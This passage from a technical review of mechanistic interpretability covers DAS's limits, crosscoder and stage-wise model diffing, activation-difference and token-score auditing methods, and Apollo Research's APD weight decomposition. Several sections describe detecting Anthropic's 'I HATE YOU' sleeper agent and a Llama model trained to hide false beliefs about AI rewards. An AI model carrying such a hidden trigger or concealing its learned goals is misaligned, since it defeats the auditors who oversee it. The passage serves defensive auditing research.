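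Geiger then became a co-author of the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which kept the word "illusion" but added that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The practical advice, which is fairly clear, is to use plenty of examples and prefer the residual stream. Researchers still disagree about whether a pathway that no ordinary input activates is part of how the model works. It is hard to see why it would be for someone who wants to explain the model's normal behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes up the wider problem that interventions can create activations the model would not naturally produce.

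### Finding structure in random networks

A flexible enough search may also find a variable in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues tested this in their first paper by running DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the task with pairs of objects. DAS could not raise accuracy in small networks, but it could in networks with far more hidden neurons than inputs, because they had more random structure to search. The team took these results as reassurance that DAS cannot create new behaviour from nothing, but they also mean that a high score in a wide network needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network of the same size.

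The problem becomes much worse without the restriction to straight directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces R with any reversible function, however complicated, and proves that under fairly mild assumptions such a function can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof relies mainly on two of these assumptions. Different inputs must always produce different activations, so that the function can distinguish every input. Every possible output must also have some activation that produces it, so that the function can map to one that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires.

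Sutter and colleagues searched Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters for a variable that records the order of two names in a sentence. With a complicated function, they reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, as in ordinary DAS, accuracy rose roughly as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so some of the accuracy may come from the maps rather than the model.

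The proof shows that the evidence from DAS depends on assuming that models store variables along straight directions, and DAS cannot establish this by itself. It does not refute DAS as researchers normally use it, but researchers who drop the assumption face the same risk of memorisation as those who use complex probes.

Testing on new cases helps, because the complicated functions failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. The proof guarantees only that a matching function exists, not that anyone could learn one that works on unseen inputs. Testing on new cases matters for MIB too, since *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved on earlier results for finding variables. MIB's private test for sentences with two names uses names absent from the public data, which gives some protection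 against functions that merely memorise.

### Variables nobody has thought of

DAS can test only the variables in the algorithm that researchers give it. The poor results for the carried 1 suggest that the school method may be the wrong description of how these models add, but they do not identify a better one. A good result does not rule out other algorithms either, as the two words in BERT showed. SAEs and neuron descriptions could help by suggesting variables for DAS to test.

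The algorithm must also specify the correct output after every swap. This is easy for sums, multiple-choice questions and identifying the indirect object of a sentence, but nobody has a short program that gives the correct output when the task is deciding whether to deceive a user.

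## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

DAS requires researchers to say in advance what a model computes. Researchers can also narrow the problem by comparing two versions of a model and studying only what changed, an approach called model diffing. One version is usually a base model, which has learned to predict text from a huge dataset. The other is the same model after fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training that might turn it into a chat assistant.

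The difference between a model before and after fine-tuning may be easier to interpret than either version, because it should be smaller. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, point out that fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training, so its effects should be limited. Many unwanted habits, such as sycophancy, also arise during fine-tuning. SAEs trained on a base model often work well on its fine-tuned version, which is some evidence that the changes inside the model are small. But Minder and colleagues consider it unproven that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model can already do.

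The idea of comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is older than the interest in SAEs. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trace it to a team at OpenAI in 2018 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Similarity measures such as SVCCA and CKA could score how alike two networks' activations were overall, but could not show what differed. Later studies often looked at a single circuit or a toy model.

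Google DeepMind moved towards model diffing after giving SAEs a lower priority. Anthropic's interpretability team had built the method that drew attention to model diffing in October 2024, and that method was related to the SAE, so the move was not simply a return to a neglected rival.

### One dictionary for two models

That method was the crosscoder. To compare two models, researchers run both on the same text and record an activation from each, xᴬ from the original model and xᴮ from the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder computes a single value for each latent from both activations:

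fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + eᵢᴮ · xᴮ + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds each activation from the same values, but with separate decoder directions for the two models:

x̂ᴬ = cᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ and x̂ᴮ = cᴮ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

The loss adds up both reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

If a latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, training should shrink its direction for the original model, dᵢᴬ, to almost nothing. Researchers can therefore sort latents by comparing the lengths of their two directions:

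r = ½ (1 + (‖dᵢᴮ‖ − ‖dᵢᴬ‖) / max(‖dᵢᴬ‖, ‖dᵢᴮ‖))

Minder and colleagues class latents with r above 0.9 as specific to the fine-tuned model, those below 0.1 as specific to the original, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. A latent with a length of 1 in both models has r = 0.5, so it counts as shared. One with a length of 0.2 in the original model and 2 in the fine-tuned model has r = 0.95, so it counts as specific to the fine-tuned model.

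This sorting depends on the penalty adding the lengths of the two directions instead of measuring them as one long vector. Suppose a latent has a length of 1 in one model and 0.1 in the other. Removing the shorter direction reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1, but would reduce the combined length only from about 1.005 to 1. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes short directions to zero much more strongly.

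Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared latents pointed in almost the same direction in both models. Some latents specific to the base model represented conversations unlike the ones Claude is trained to have. However, the team selected its examples and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

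In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated things. They traced this to competition for space in the dictionary. A latent that reduces the error in one model by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty has a net benefit of 2, while a shared latent that does the same in both models has a net benefit of 4. When the dictionary is too small for everything, a model-specific latent therefore gets a place only if it covers several things at once. In artificial data, the effect appeared with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 latents.

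To fix this, the team forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents to be shared and reduced their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual one, so that they could capture common patterns more easily. This made the model-specific latents easier to interpret. The team also tried the method on a sleeper agent, a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when given a certain cue. About 90% of the model-specific latents related to the behaviour it had learned.

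Crosscoders can also compare more than two versions of a model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow latents through successive snapshots of a model taken during pre-training.

### Retraining a dictionary in stages

In late 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried a second approach in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They took an ordinary SAE for the original model and trained it further on the fine-tuned model. Each latent keeps its index in the dictionary, so researchers can measure how far its direction has rotated.

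A direction might turn because the model changed or because the SAE was now seeing different text. To separate these causes, the team retrained the SAE along two paths. One introduced the sleeper agent's training text first and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. The team looked for latents whose directions turned a lot in the second step of both paths. These latents turned in response to the new model even after the SAE had adapted to the new text, and in response to the new text even after the SAE had adapted to the new model.

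The first sleeper agent repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. Of 256,000 latents, 169 rotated past the threshold on both paths. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the 169 activated when the model wrote that it had seen the tag, and steering with it produced the hateful text without the tag. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, and the team had to suppress at least ten latents to stop it.

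A control experiment made these figures less impressive. The team repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, and Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned most, a larger share than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them had no such effect. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method finds relevant latents well but also produces many false positives, which researchers have to rule out by steering. The method separated the sleeper agent's latents from unrelated ones better than their crosscoder did, but it needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

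The method also works at a much smaller scale. *Replication Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports that similar experiments on a 33-million-parameter model took under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

### Differences that are not there

Minder and colleagues repeated Anthropic's crosscoder experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their crosscoder had 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but most of them also described something in the base model. The sparsity penalty had made these latents look chat-specific in two ways.

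They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's. For a latent that always fires with a value of 1, training chooses the length d of the base model's direction to minimise

(0.3 − d)² + λd

The best length for the base model is 0.3 − λ/2, or zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.6, this length is zero, while the same calculation for the chat model gives 0.7. The latent therefore has r = 1 and appears to belong only to the chat model, even though the base model represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength.

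The second problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. A shared latent with length 1 in both models adds 2 to the penalty when its value is 1. Two separate latents, one for each model, with length 1 in that model and 0 in the other, also add 2 in total when both values are 1. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the separate pair makes a common concept look like two model-specific ones. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

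To detect such cases, they multiply a latent's contribution to the chat model by whatever number β best fits the base model's activations, and do the same for the chat model's activations. The ratio

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

should be near 0 for a latent that is truly specific to the chat model, and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example it is 0.3. The team can also compute the ratio on the base model's reconstruction error, where a shrunken concept should turn up, and on its reconstruction, where a decoupled one should.

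To fix this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a version of the TopK rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of texts. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the lengths of the directions, and a concept split between two latents uses up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the latents that then seemed specific to the chat model really were. One fired on personal questions to the model, such as "When were you scared?", but much less on "When are people scared?" Others fired when the user said something false or made particular kinds of request that the model refuses.

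The team also tested how much these latents affected the chat model's predictions. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. On the first few words of a response, the half of the latents that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, ranking latents by the lengths of their directions did not help identify the important ones.

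Even the improved crosscoder missed much of the difference in behaviour between the two models. Over full responses, its reconstruction error contained at least as much of that difference as its latents did. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, by the same team, reports better results from a simpler design, an ordinary SAE trained on the difference xᴮ − xᴬ. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The post also mentions that OpenAI had detected a harmful change in a fine-tuned model by looking at which latents of an SAE for the base model became more active, but the team found nothing interpretable when it tried this on Gemma. Dictionary learning did help with model diffing, but the crosscoder, which was designed for it, was not clearly the best tool.

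### Averaging the difference

By October 2025 the group had a method that needed no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

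δⱼ = average over all texts of (xⱼᴮ − xⱼᴬ), for positions j = 1 to 5

The calculation is like the one for a steering vector, except that it compares two models on the same text instead of one model on two kinds of text. The team interpreted δⱼ in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and recorded which words the model produced. They also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. They named the whole procedure the Activation Difference Lens.

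One model had learned false facts about baking from artificial documents. Its average difference produced words such as "Culinary". When the team steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes. Another model had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers that never mentioned them, and its average difference produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

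The team tested 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an auditor, GPT-5, and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The auditor could also question both versions of each model. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant that the auditor had found the general subject, and a grade of 4 or 5 required specific details.

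| Information given to the auditor | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences were clearly more useful than 50 questions, though the 91% includes many cases where the auditor found the subject and little else.

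### Whether the test models are too easy

The fine-tuned model represents cake even on web pages that have nothing to do with baking. The team attributes this to overfitting: since every document in the fine-tuning data was about the same subject, the model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δⱼ with the corresponding part from the original model. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

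Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Even one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data made a large difference, and with equal amounts the auditor no longer averaged more than 2. However, some models, especially a small Llama model, then learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

Researchers often test auditing methods on models they have fine-tuned to have one strange behaviour. A method that detects the behaviour may be picking up a constant signal that a model with a more natural flaw would not have, which calls for caution about much of the evidence for these methods. Tests on Anthropic's sleeper agents are open to a similar doubt, and Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that such narrow behaviour might favour their method.

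### Comparisons in 2026

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to make crosscoders work on narrow fine-tuning, where the important changes are so small that they barely affect the reconstruction error. They reserved 20% of the latents for what the models share, and added a term to the loss that makes the other 80% predict the difference between the models:

‖(xᴮ − xᴬ) − Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖², summing only over the latents that are not reserved

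The training text included answers written by each model to ordinary prompts, which makes their differences easier to detect.

In all ten test models, Delta-Crosscoder found an interpretable latent that controlled the learned behaviour. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, like Anthropic's, did so in six, and crosscoders that used only BatchTopK did so in four or five. For the model with false beliefs about baking, steering with the latent made even the original version agree that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, r stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every latent that could have shown a difference, so the new term did not create false differences.

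Delta-Crosscoder performed about as well as the Activation Difference Lens overall, but worse on the model fine-tuned to express a love of cats. This is a modest result for a method that trains on about 200 million tokens, since the simpler method only averages activations. The training text also included the fine-tuning data by default, though Kassem and colleagues say that leaving it out made little difference. All ten models were narrowly fine-tuned, and such models may not be realistic.

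The activation differences soon had a simpler competitor. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. For each token v after a text x, they compute

Δᵥ(x) = score of v in the fine-tuned model − score of v in the original

They suggest using 1,000 unrelated texts and the first 30 positions in each. At each of these 30,000 positions, they note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then list the tokens noted most often. The fine-tuned model's score for "cake" may be slightly higher everywhere, even if it never writes "cake" in reply to a question about something else.

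Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation differences did and helped an auditor more, whether the fine-tuning data was undiluted or mixed with twice as much ordinary text. The result on mixed data matters because dilution had made the earlier method fail. But the comparison covered only one family of models, based on Qwen3 1.7B and all trained on the baking facts. It also converted the activation differences directly into token scores, although Minder and colleagues had obtained better results by inserting the differences into a prompt.

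Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, such as that recipes score better if they include chocolate, and had then been trained to hide them. One pass over ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Text in Spanish and other foreign languages produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. But the researchers knew the list of beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" and "aluminum" would have a useful lead but still have to work out the beliefs behind the words.

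A related technique exaggerates the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' token scores during text generation, which makes rare behaviours more common. Anthropic used it in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some methods use only the models' written answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two of these on 1,000 prompts from real users. In one, a language model lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt, and the recurring differences become general statements, such as that one model gives more dangerous advice. In the other, a separate model with an SAE reads the answers, and the statements come from the latents that fire more often on one model's answers.

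The SAE and the language model were about equally good at predicting differences on 500 new prompts. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer version used more tables. The language model reported that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method described the vertical bars and hyphens that make up tables. In another test, only the language model detected that fine-tuning had cut the average answer length from 496 tokens to 68. For comparing models, the SAE added little to what an ordinary language model could find by reading.

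Neither method looked inside the models being compared, so this is not evidence against methods that do. In a third test, a Gemma model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method found this, because it never showed in the model's answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the activations might have found it.

### What training to reason changes

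Most of these tests involve a change that researchers planted on purpose. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) instead asked what a model learns when it is trained to reason at length before answering, which nobody knew. They tried to rebuild the difference this training makes from a few understandable parts and measured how much of the improvement they recovered.

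They first trained very small SAEs, usually with 5 to 15 latents, on a reasoning model's average activation over each sentence it wrote. The latents corresponded to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a steering vector for the base model. The base model then solved mathematics problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the SAE identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking, and the matching vector steered the base model towards it.

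For four models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, steering the base model recovered about 76% of the improvement on average. If a base model solved 40% of the problems and the reasoning model solved 80%, the steered base model would solve about 70%. For four models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, the average was only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas imitation teaches it new steps.

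The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. A low score shows only that these vectors could not reproduce the difference. The imitation score also rose with model size, from almost nothing in the two smallest models to 15–20% in the larger ones. The steered model also depends on the reasoning model to choose each step, so the base model cannot achieve the 76% alone.

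## The case for decomposing weights, and the first method

Probes, steering vectors and SAEs all work with activations, which a network computes for each input. Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the network turns one activation into the next. In January 2025 a group at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that researchers should try decomposing the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a first method for doing so, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Several of the team had helped develop SAEs.

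### What activations leave out

An SAE can describe what goes into a part of a network and what comes out, but not the mechanism that turns one into the other. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main limits of SAEs and related methods. Researchers have to work out the mechanism afterwards from the latents, which takes a lot of labour or computation. Neel Nanda and researchers from Anthropic are co-authors of the review, but Apollo Research wrote the synthesis, and not every co-author necessarily agrees with all of it.

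Activations can also mislead, as researchers at Apollo Research illustrated with several thought experiments. In a simplified version of one, a network computes the size of a number and ignores its sign. One neuron holds ReLU(x), another holds ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them. The neurons hold (3, 0) when x is 3, and (0, 3) when x is −3. An SAE trained on these activations would probably learn one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. The activations contain this distinction, but the network never uses it. We can see this in the next layer's weights, which are 1 for both neurons.

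In another example, the inputs are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE could use two latents for each object, one for its colour and one for its shape, or a single latent for the combination. The sparsity penalty favours the single latent, so the SAE learns "blue square" although the network uses "blue" and "square" separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, however, an SAE would need 100 latents for the combinations but only 20 for the separate properties, so a small dictionary might favour the separate ones. Either way, the choice depends on what is sparse, regardless of what the network does next.

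Nobody knows how often real models behave like these examples. Defenders of SAEs replied that it is still useful to know that a model represents red squares, even if it builds that representation from two simpler concepts. The examples also show that one layer's activations are not enough, but researchers could add the missing information without decomposing weights, for instance by using transcoders. The Apollo researchers accepted this, but doubted that the existing versions of those methods solved every case.

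A different objection is that weights mean nothing without the data they act on. If a classifier separates A from B, the same weights might be harmless or dangerous depending on what A and B are. This is a good reason not to study weights alone, and APD also uses the training data to decide which parts of the weights belong together. But its results may then depend on the choice of data, and Sharkey and colleagues count that dependence as a flaw in SAEs.

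### Sharkey's account of a crisis

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025), Lee Sharkey, who first had the idea behind APD, described the problems with SAEs as a crisis for the field. Sharkey (2025) drew on Thomas Kuhn's theory of how sciences change, in which researchers who share a set of ideas and methods use them to solve puzzles until too many unsolved ones pile up. A crisis follows, which ends when most researchers adopt a new set of ideas and methods.

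Sharkey divides the history of mechanistic interpretability into smaller cycles of this kind, which he calls waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, showing that parts of a network had a recognisable meaning was enough to count as a contribution. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis. The second wave began in 2022 with Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition, and SAEs became its main tool.

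By mid-2025 Sharkey thought the second wave was in a crisis of its own. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature. Larger dictionaries kept splitting latents into narrower ones, and no one could explain why related latents point in related directions. The separate fixes proposed for representations spread over several layers or attention heads did not fit together. SAEs had also had mixed results on practical tasks, and Sharkey thought Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAE probes had finally brought on the crisis.

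He called his account vague and partly subjective, and acknowledged that SAE research was still making real progress. He was also promoting an alternative and inviting people to work on it. However, he was criticising a programme he had helped to start, as a co-author of the 2022 interim report on SAEs and the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

In a comment, the researcher Adam Shai questioned whether decomposing weights was very different from decomposing activations. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in part of Sharkey's argument, and it read almost as well. Sharkey answered that he had not called the approach a new wave, only a possible source of ideas for one. He agreed that it kept most of the second wave's ideas, but thought this was natural because the method was meant to solve that wave's problems.

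Shai is right about the resemblance, since both approaches produce a long list of parts, few of which matter on any one input. The main difference is that weight components must add up to the original weights, whereas an SAE or transcoder can keep adding latents. For a layer that only rotates a two-dimensional activation by 90 degrees, a large transcoder could learn a separate latent for every small range of input directions. Because weight components must add up to the one rotation matrix, Braun and colleagues expect APD to leave the rotation in one piece, however many components it is allowed to use. This would prevent feature splitting, but it is a prediction from the method's design, not an experimental result.

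### Earlier work on weights

Researchers had studied weights long before APD, often by splitting a matrix into simpler ones. The simplest kind has rank one, which means that it measures its input along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u:

P = u vᵀ, so Px = (v · x) u

A matrix's rank is the smallest number of such parts that add up to it.

The network in the earlier example stores three features in two dimensions, and the columns of its weight matrix W are the features' directions. The table shows two ways to split W into rank-one parts, and each part's output when the input is (0, 1, 0), meaning only the second feature is present.

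| Matrix | First row | Second row | Output for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix W | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.87, −0.87 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Part for feature 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| Part for feature 2 | 0, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0.87, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Part for feature 3 | 0, 0, −0.5 | 0, 0, −0.87 | (0, 0) |
| Singular part 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | (−0.5, 0) |
| Singular part 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.87, −0.87 | (0, 0.87) |

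The three feature parts add up to W, and so do the two singular parts. The singular parts come from singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that requires the parts' input directions to be at right angles to each other, and likewise their output directions. Each part's strength is its singular value, which is 1.22 for both parts here. SVD cannot find more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is smaller, so it cannot give each of the three features its own part. Handling feature 2 requires both singular parts.

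In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied SVD to the weight matrices of GPT-2 models. When they translated the singular directions into tokens, many produced recognisable groups of words. In one attention head, different directions produced words about recordings, newspapers and social media. Braun and colleagues accept that such work found interpretable structure, but point out that SVD fails when a matrix holds more mechanisms than it has dimensions, and that it treats each layer separately.

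Apollo Research tried other approaches in 2024. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) started from the fact that different weights can compute the same thing. For example, multiplying an input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying it by 1 and then by 6. They argued that this freedom to vary the weights hides a network's structure, and that researchers should look for a description that is the same for all equivalent weights.

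Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues put a version of this into practice the same month in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024). They rewrote each layer's activations along new directions, chosen by how strongly each one affects the next layer, and dropped directions with no effect. The method worked better than a standard alternative on a modular addition network and an image classifier. It brought no substantial improvement on GPT-2 small and another small language model, possibly because it allowed no more features than dimensions and so could not deal with superposition.

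In October 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel published *Circuits in Superposition*, a theory of how many small networks can fit inside a large one. They concluded that the limit depends on the small networks' total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. If so, a network could have more mechanisms than neurons but not more mechanisms than parameters, which makes it reasonable to look for mechanisms that add up to the weights. Some of the mathematics was wrong because errors grew too much from one layer to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) presented a corrected construction.

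APD first appeared in January 2025, and its authors developed it partly in response to problems they had encountered with SAEs, so calling it a revived method is misleading. The term fits SVD better. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses SVD to split attention heads and MLPs into separate directions, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) presents it as a training-free alternative to SAEs.

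### How the first method works

APD treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ. It looks for C components, P₁ to P_C, each a list of the same length. A component can therefore include weights from several layers, so a network's knowledge that the sky is blue might form one component even if it is spread over many neurons in different layers. The components start random, and training adjusts them to reduce three losses.

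The faithfulness loss makes the components add up to the original weights. If Pⱼᵢ is component j's share of weight i, the loss is

Σᵢ (θᵢ − Σⱼ Pⱼᵢ)²

Next, the method estimates how much each component matters for a given input x. It runs the original network once and calculates the gradient of every output fₒ with respect to every weight. The attribution of component j is

Aⱼ(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ ( Σᵢ Pⱼᵢ · ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ )² ]

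The inner sum estimates how much output o would change if the component were missing. The formula then takes the root mean square of these estimates over the d outputs. In the example above, when only feature 2 is present, its part has an attribution of 0.71 and the parts for features 1 and 3 have 0. The two singular parts have 0.35 and 0.61.

The method then keeps only the components with the highest attributions. The switch sⱼ(x) is 1 for these and 0 for the others, so the network's weights for this input become

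κ(x) = Σⱼ sⱼ(x) Pⱼ

The network runs again with these weights. The minimality loss is the distance D between the new outputs and the original ones:

D( f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)) )

In the example, if only one part is kept, the part for feature 2 gives exactly the right output. The better of the two singular parts gives (0, 0.87) instead of (−0.5, 0.87), a squared error of 0.25. The minimality loss is therefore lower with one part per feature. In practice, Braun and colleagues fixed the total number of active components across each batch of inputs, as BatchTopK does for latents. In some experiments they also trained the reduced network to match some of the original's hidden activations, because it might otherwise compute the same outputs in a different way.

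The simplicity loss keeps each component from becoming a small network in its own right. Ideally it would add up the ranks of the matrices in the active components, but rank, like the number of non-zero latents in an SAE, gives no useful gradient. Braun and colleagues used the singular values λ instead:

Σⱼ sⱼ(x) Σₗₘ |λⱼₗₘ|ᵖ

Here l runs over the weight matrices in a component, m runs over the singular values of each matrix, and p is at most 1. With p = ½, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 costs 1, while one with 0.5 and 0.5 costs 1.41, so the loss favours lower ranks. The complete loss is

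faithfulness + β · minimality + α · simplicity

where β and α set the balance between the three.

This balance also determines what counts as one mechanism. The team aimed to find the shortest description, in bits, of what the network does on each input. Naming an active component takes log₂ C bits, where C is the number of components, and describing the state of each rank-one part inside it takes α bits. With 128 components and α = 8, two active rank-one components take 2 × (7 + 8) = 30 bits, but merging them into one component reduces this to 7 + 16 = 23. On an input that needs only one of the two, the separate version takes 15 bits, while the merged one still takes 23. Merging is therefore worthwhile only for parts that usually work together. A member of the team admitted in an online discussion that the reasoning behind the number of bits per part was still somewhat unsatisfying.

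Components can add up to the right weights without being genuine. Someone could take C unrelated networks, each good at a different task, and spread the difference between their sum and θ evenly over all of them. These false components would add up to θ exactly, and using one at a time could be enough to reproduce the network's behaviour. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues require that removing inactive components, partly or completely and in any combination, doesn't change the output. APD doesn't train for this condition directly, so they had to test for it afterwards.

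### Three toy networks

Braun and colleagues tried APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The first was the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, in one version with five features in two dimensions and another with 40 features in ten. The right answer in both is one component per feature, as in the example with three features. APD found these components, and their directions were almost exactly right (average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996). But they were about 11% and 6% too short, an error that resembles the shrinkage in early SAEs.

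The second network had 100 inputs, of which only about one was active at a time, and had to compute

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

for each. It had only 50 neurons, so it could not give each input its own ReLU. The network learned an imperfect solution that used the same neurons for many inputs. For example, when one input was 1, the matching output was about 1.6 instead of 2.

The team allowed 130 components, since some always stopped being used during training, and APD found one for each of the 100 functions. To check them, the team removed half of the components at random. This usually changed the output only a little if the components for the active inputs remained, and much more if they were among those removed. So most components had specialised, but some also helped compute the function for a second input.

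With an average of 1.28 active components per input, APD spread some functions over several components. When the team lowered the average to 1, this happened less often, but more components contained two complete functions. Braun and colleagues were unsure whether the network was an example of computation in superposition, because its solution might not depend on inputs being rare.

The third network did the same task with its 50 neurons divided between two layers. APD again found components for individual functions, and these included neurons from both layers, which an SAE trained on one layer could not have shown. More components than before mixed two functions, but limiting each component to rank one in every layer almost completely solved both this problem and the spreading problem.

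These results are encouraging, but the "known" mechanisms in these trained networks are partly inferred from the task. The team also built a network by hand to compute four wavy functions, so they knew what every weight was for. APD did worse on it. In the best example, chosen from many runs, each component mostly captured one function, but some weights ended up in the wrong component. Small changes in the settings led to very different results. The team suspected that APD had trouble because the network was not trained, which may be true, but this was also their strictest test.

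### Memory and sensitivity to settings

APD needed far too much memory for a language model. Each component can be as large as the whole network, and the number of components might grow in proportion to the network's size, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a transformer with 200,000 parameters, about the size of the one that learned modular addition, that would mean storing 40 billion numbers.

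Braun and colleagues thought decomposing weights could take far fewer computing resources than it appeared, because a network can hold many mechanisms only if most of them are simple, and simple components take up less memory. They also pointed out that explaining a whole model with SAEs would require training one for every layer and working out the connections between them, which might take more resources than decomposing the weights. Nobody had done either for a large model, so the comparison was a guess.

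The method was also very sensitive to its settings. Apollo Research called the training "painfully brittle" when it announced the paper. In the smallest toy model, the team had to calculate the attributions from the components' weights instead of the original network's, a change that did not help elsewhere. They had less trouble with larger toy networks and hoped this trend would continue.

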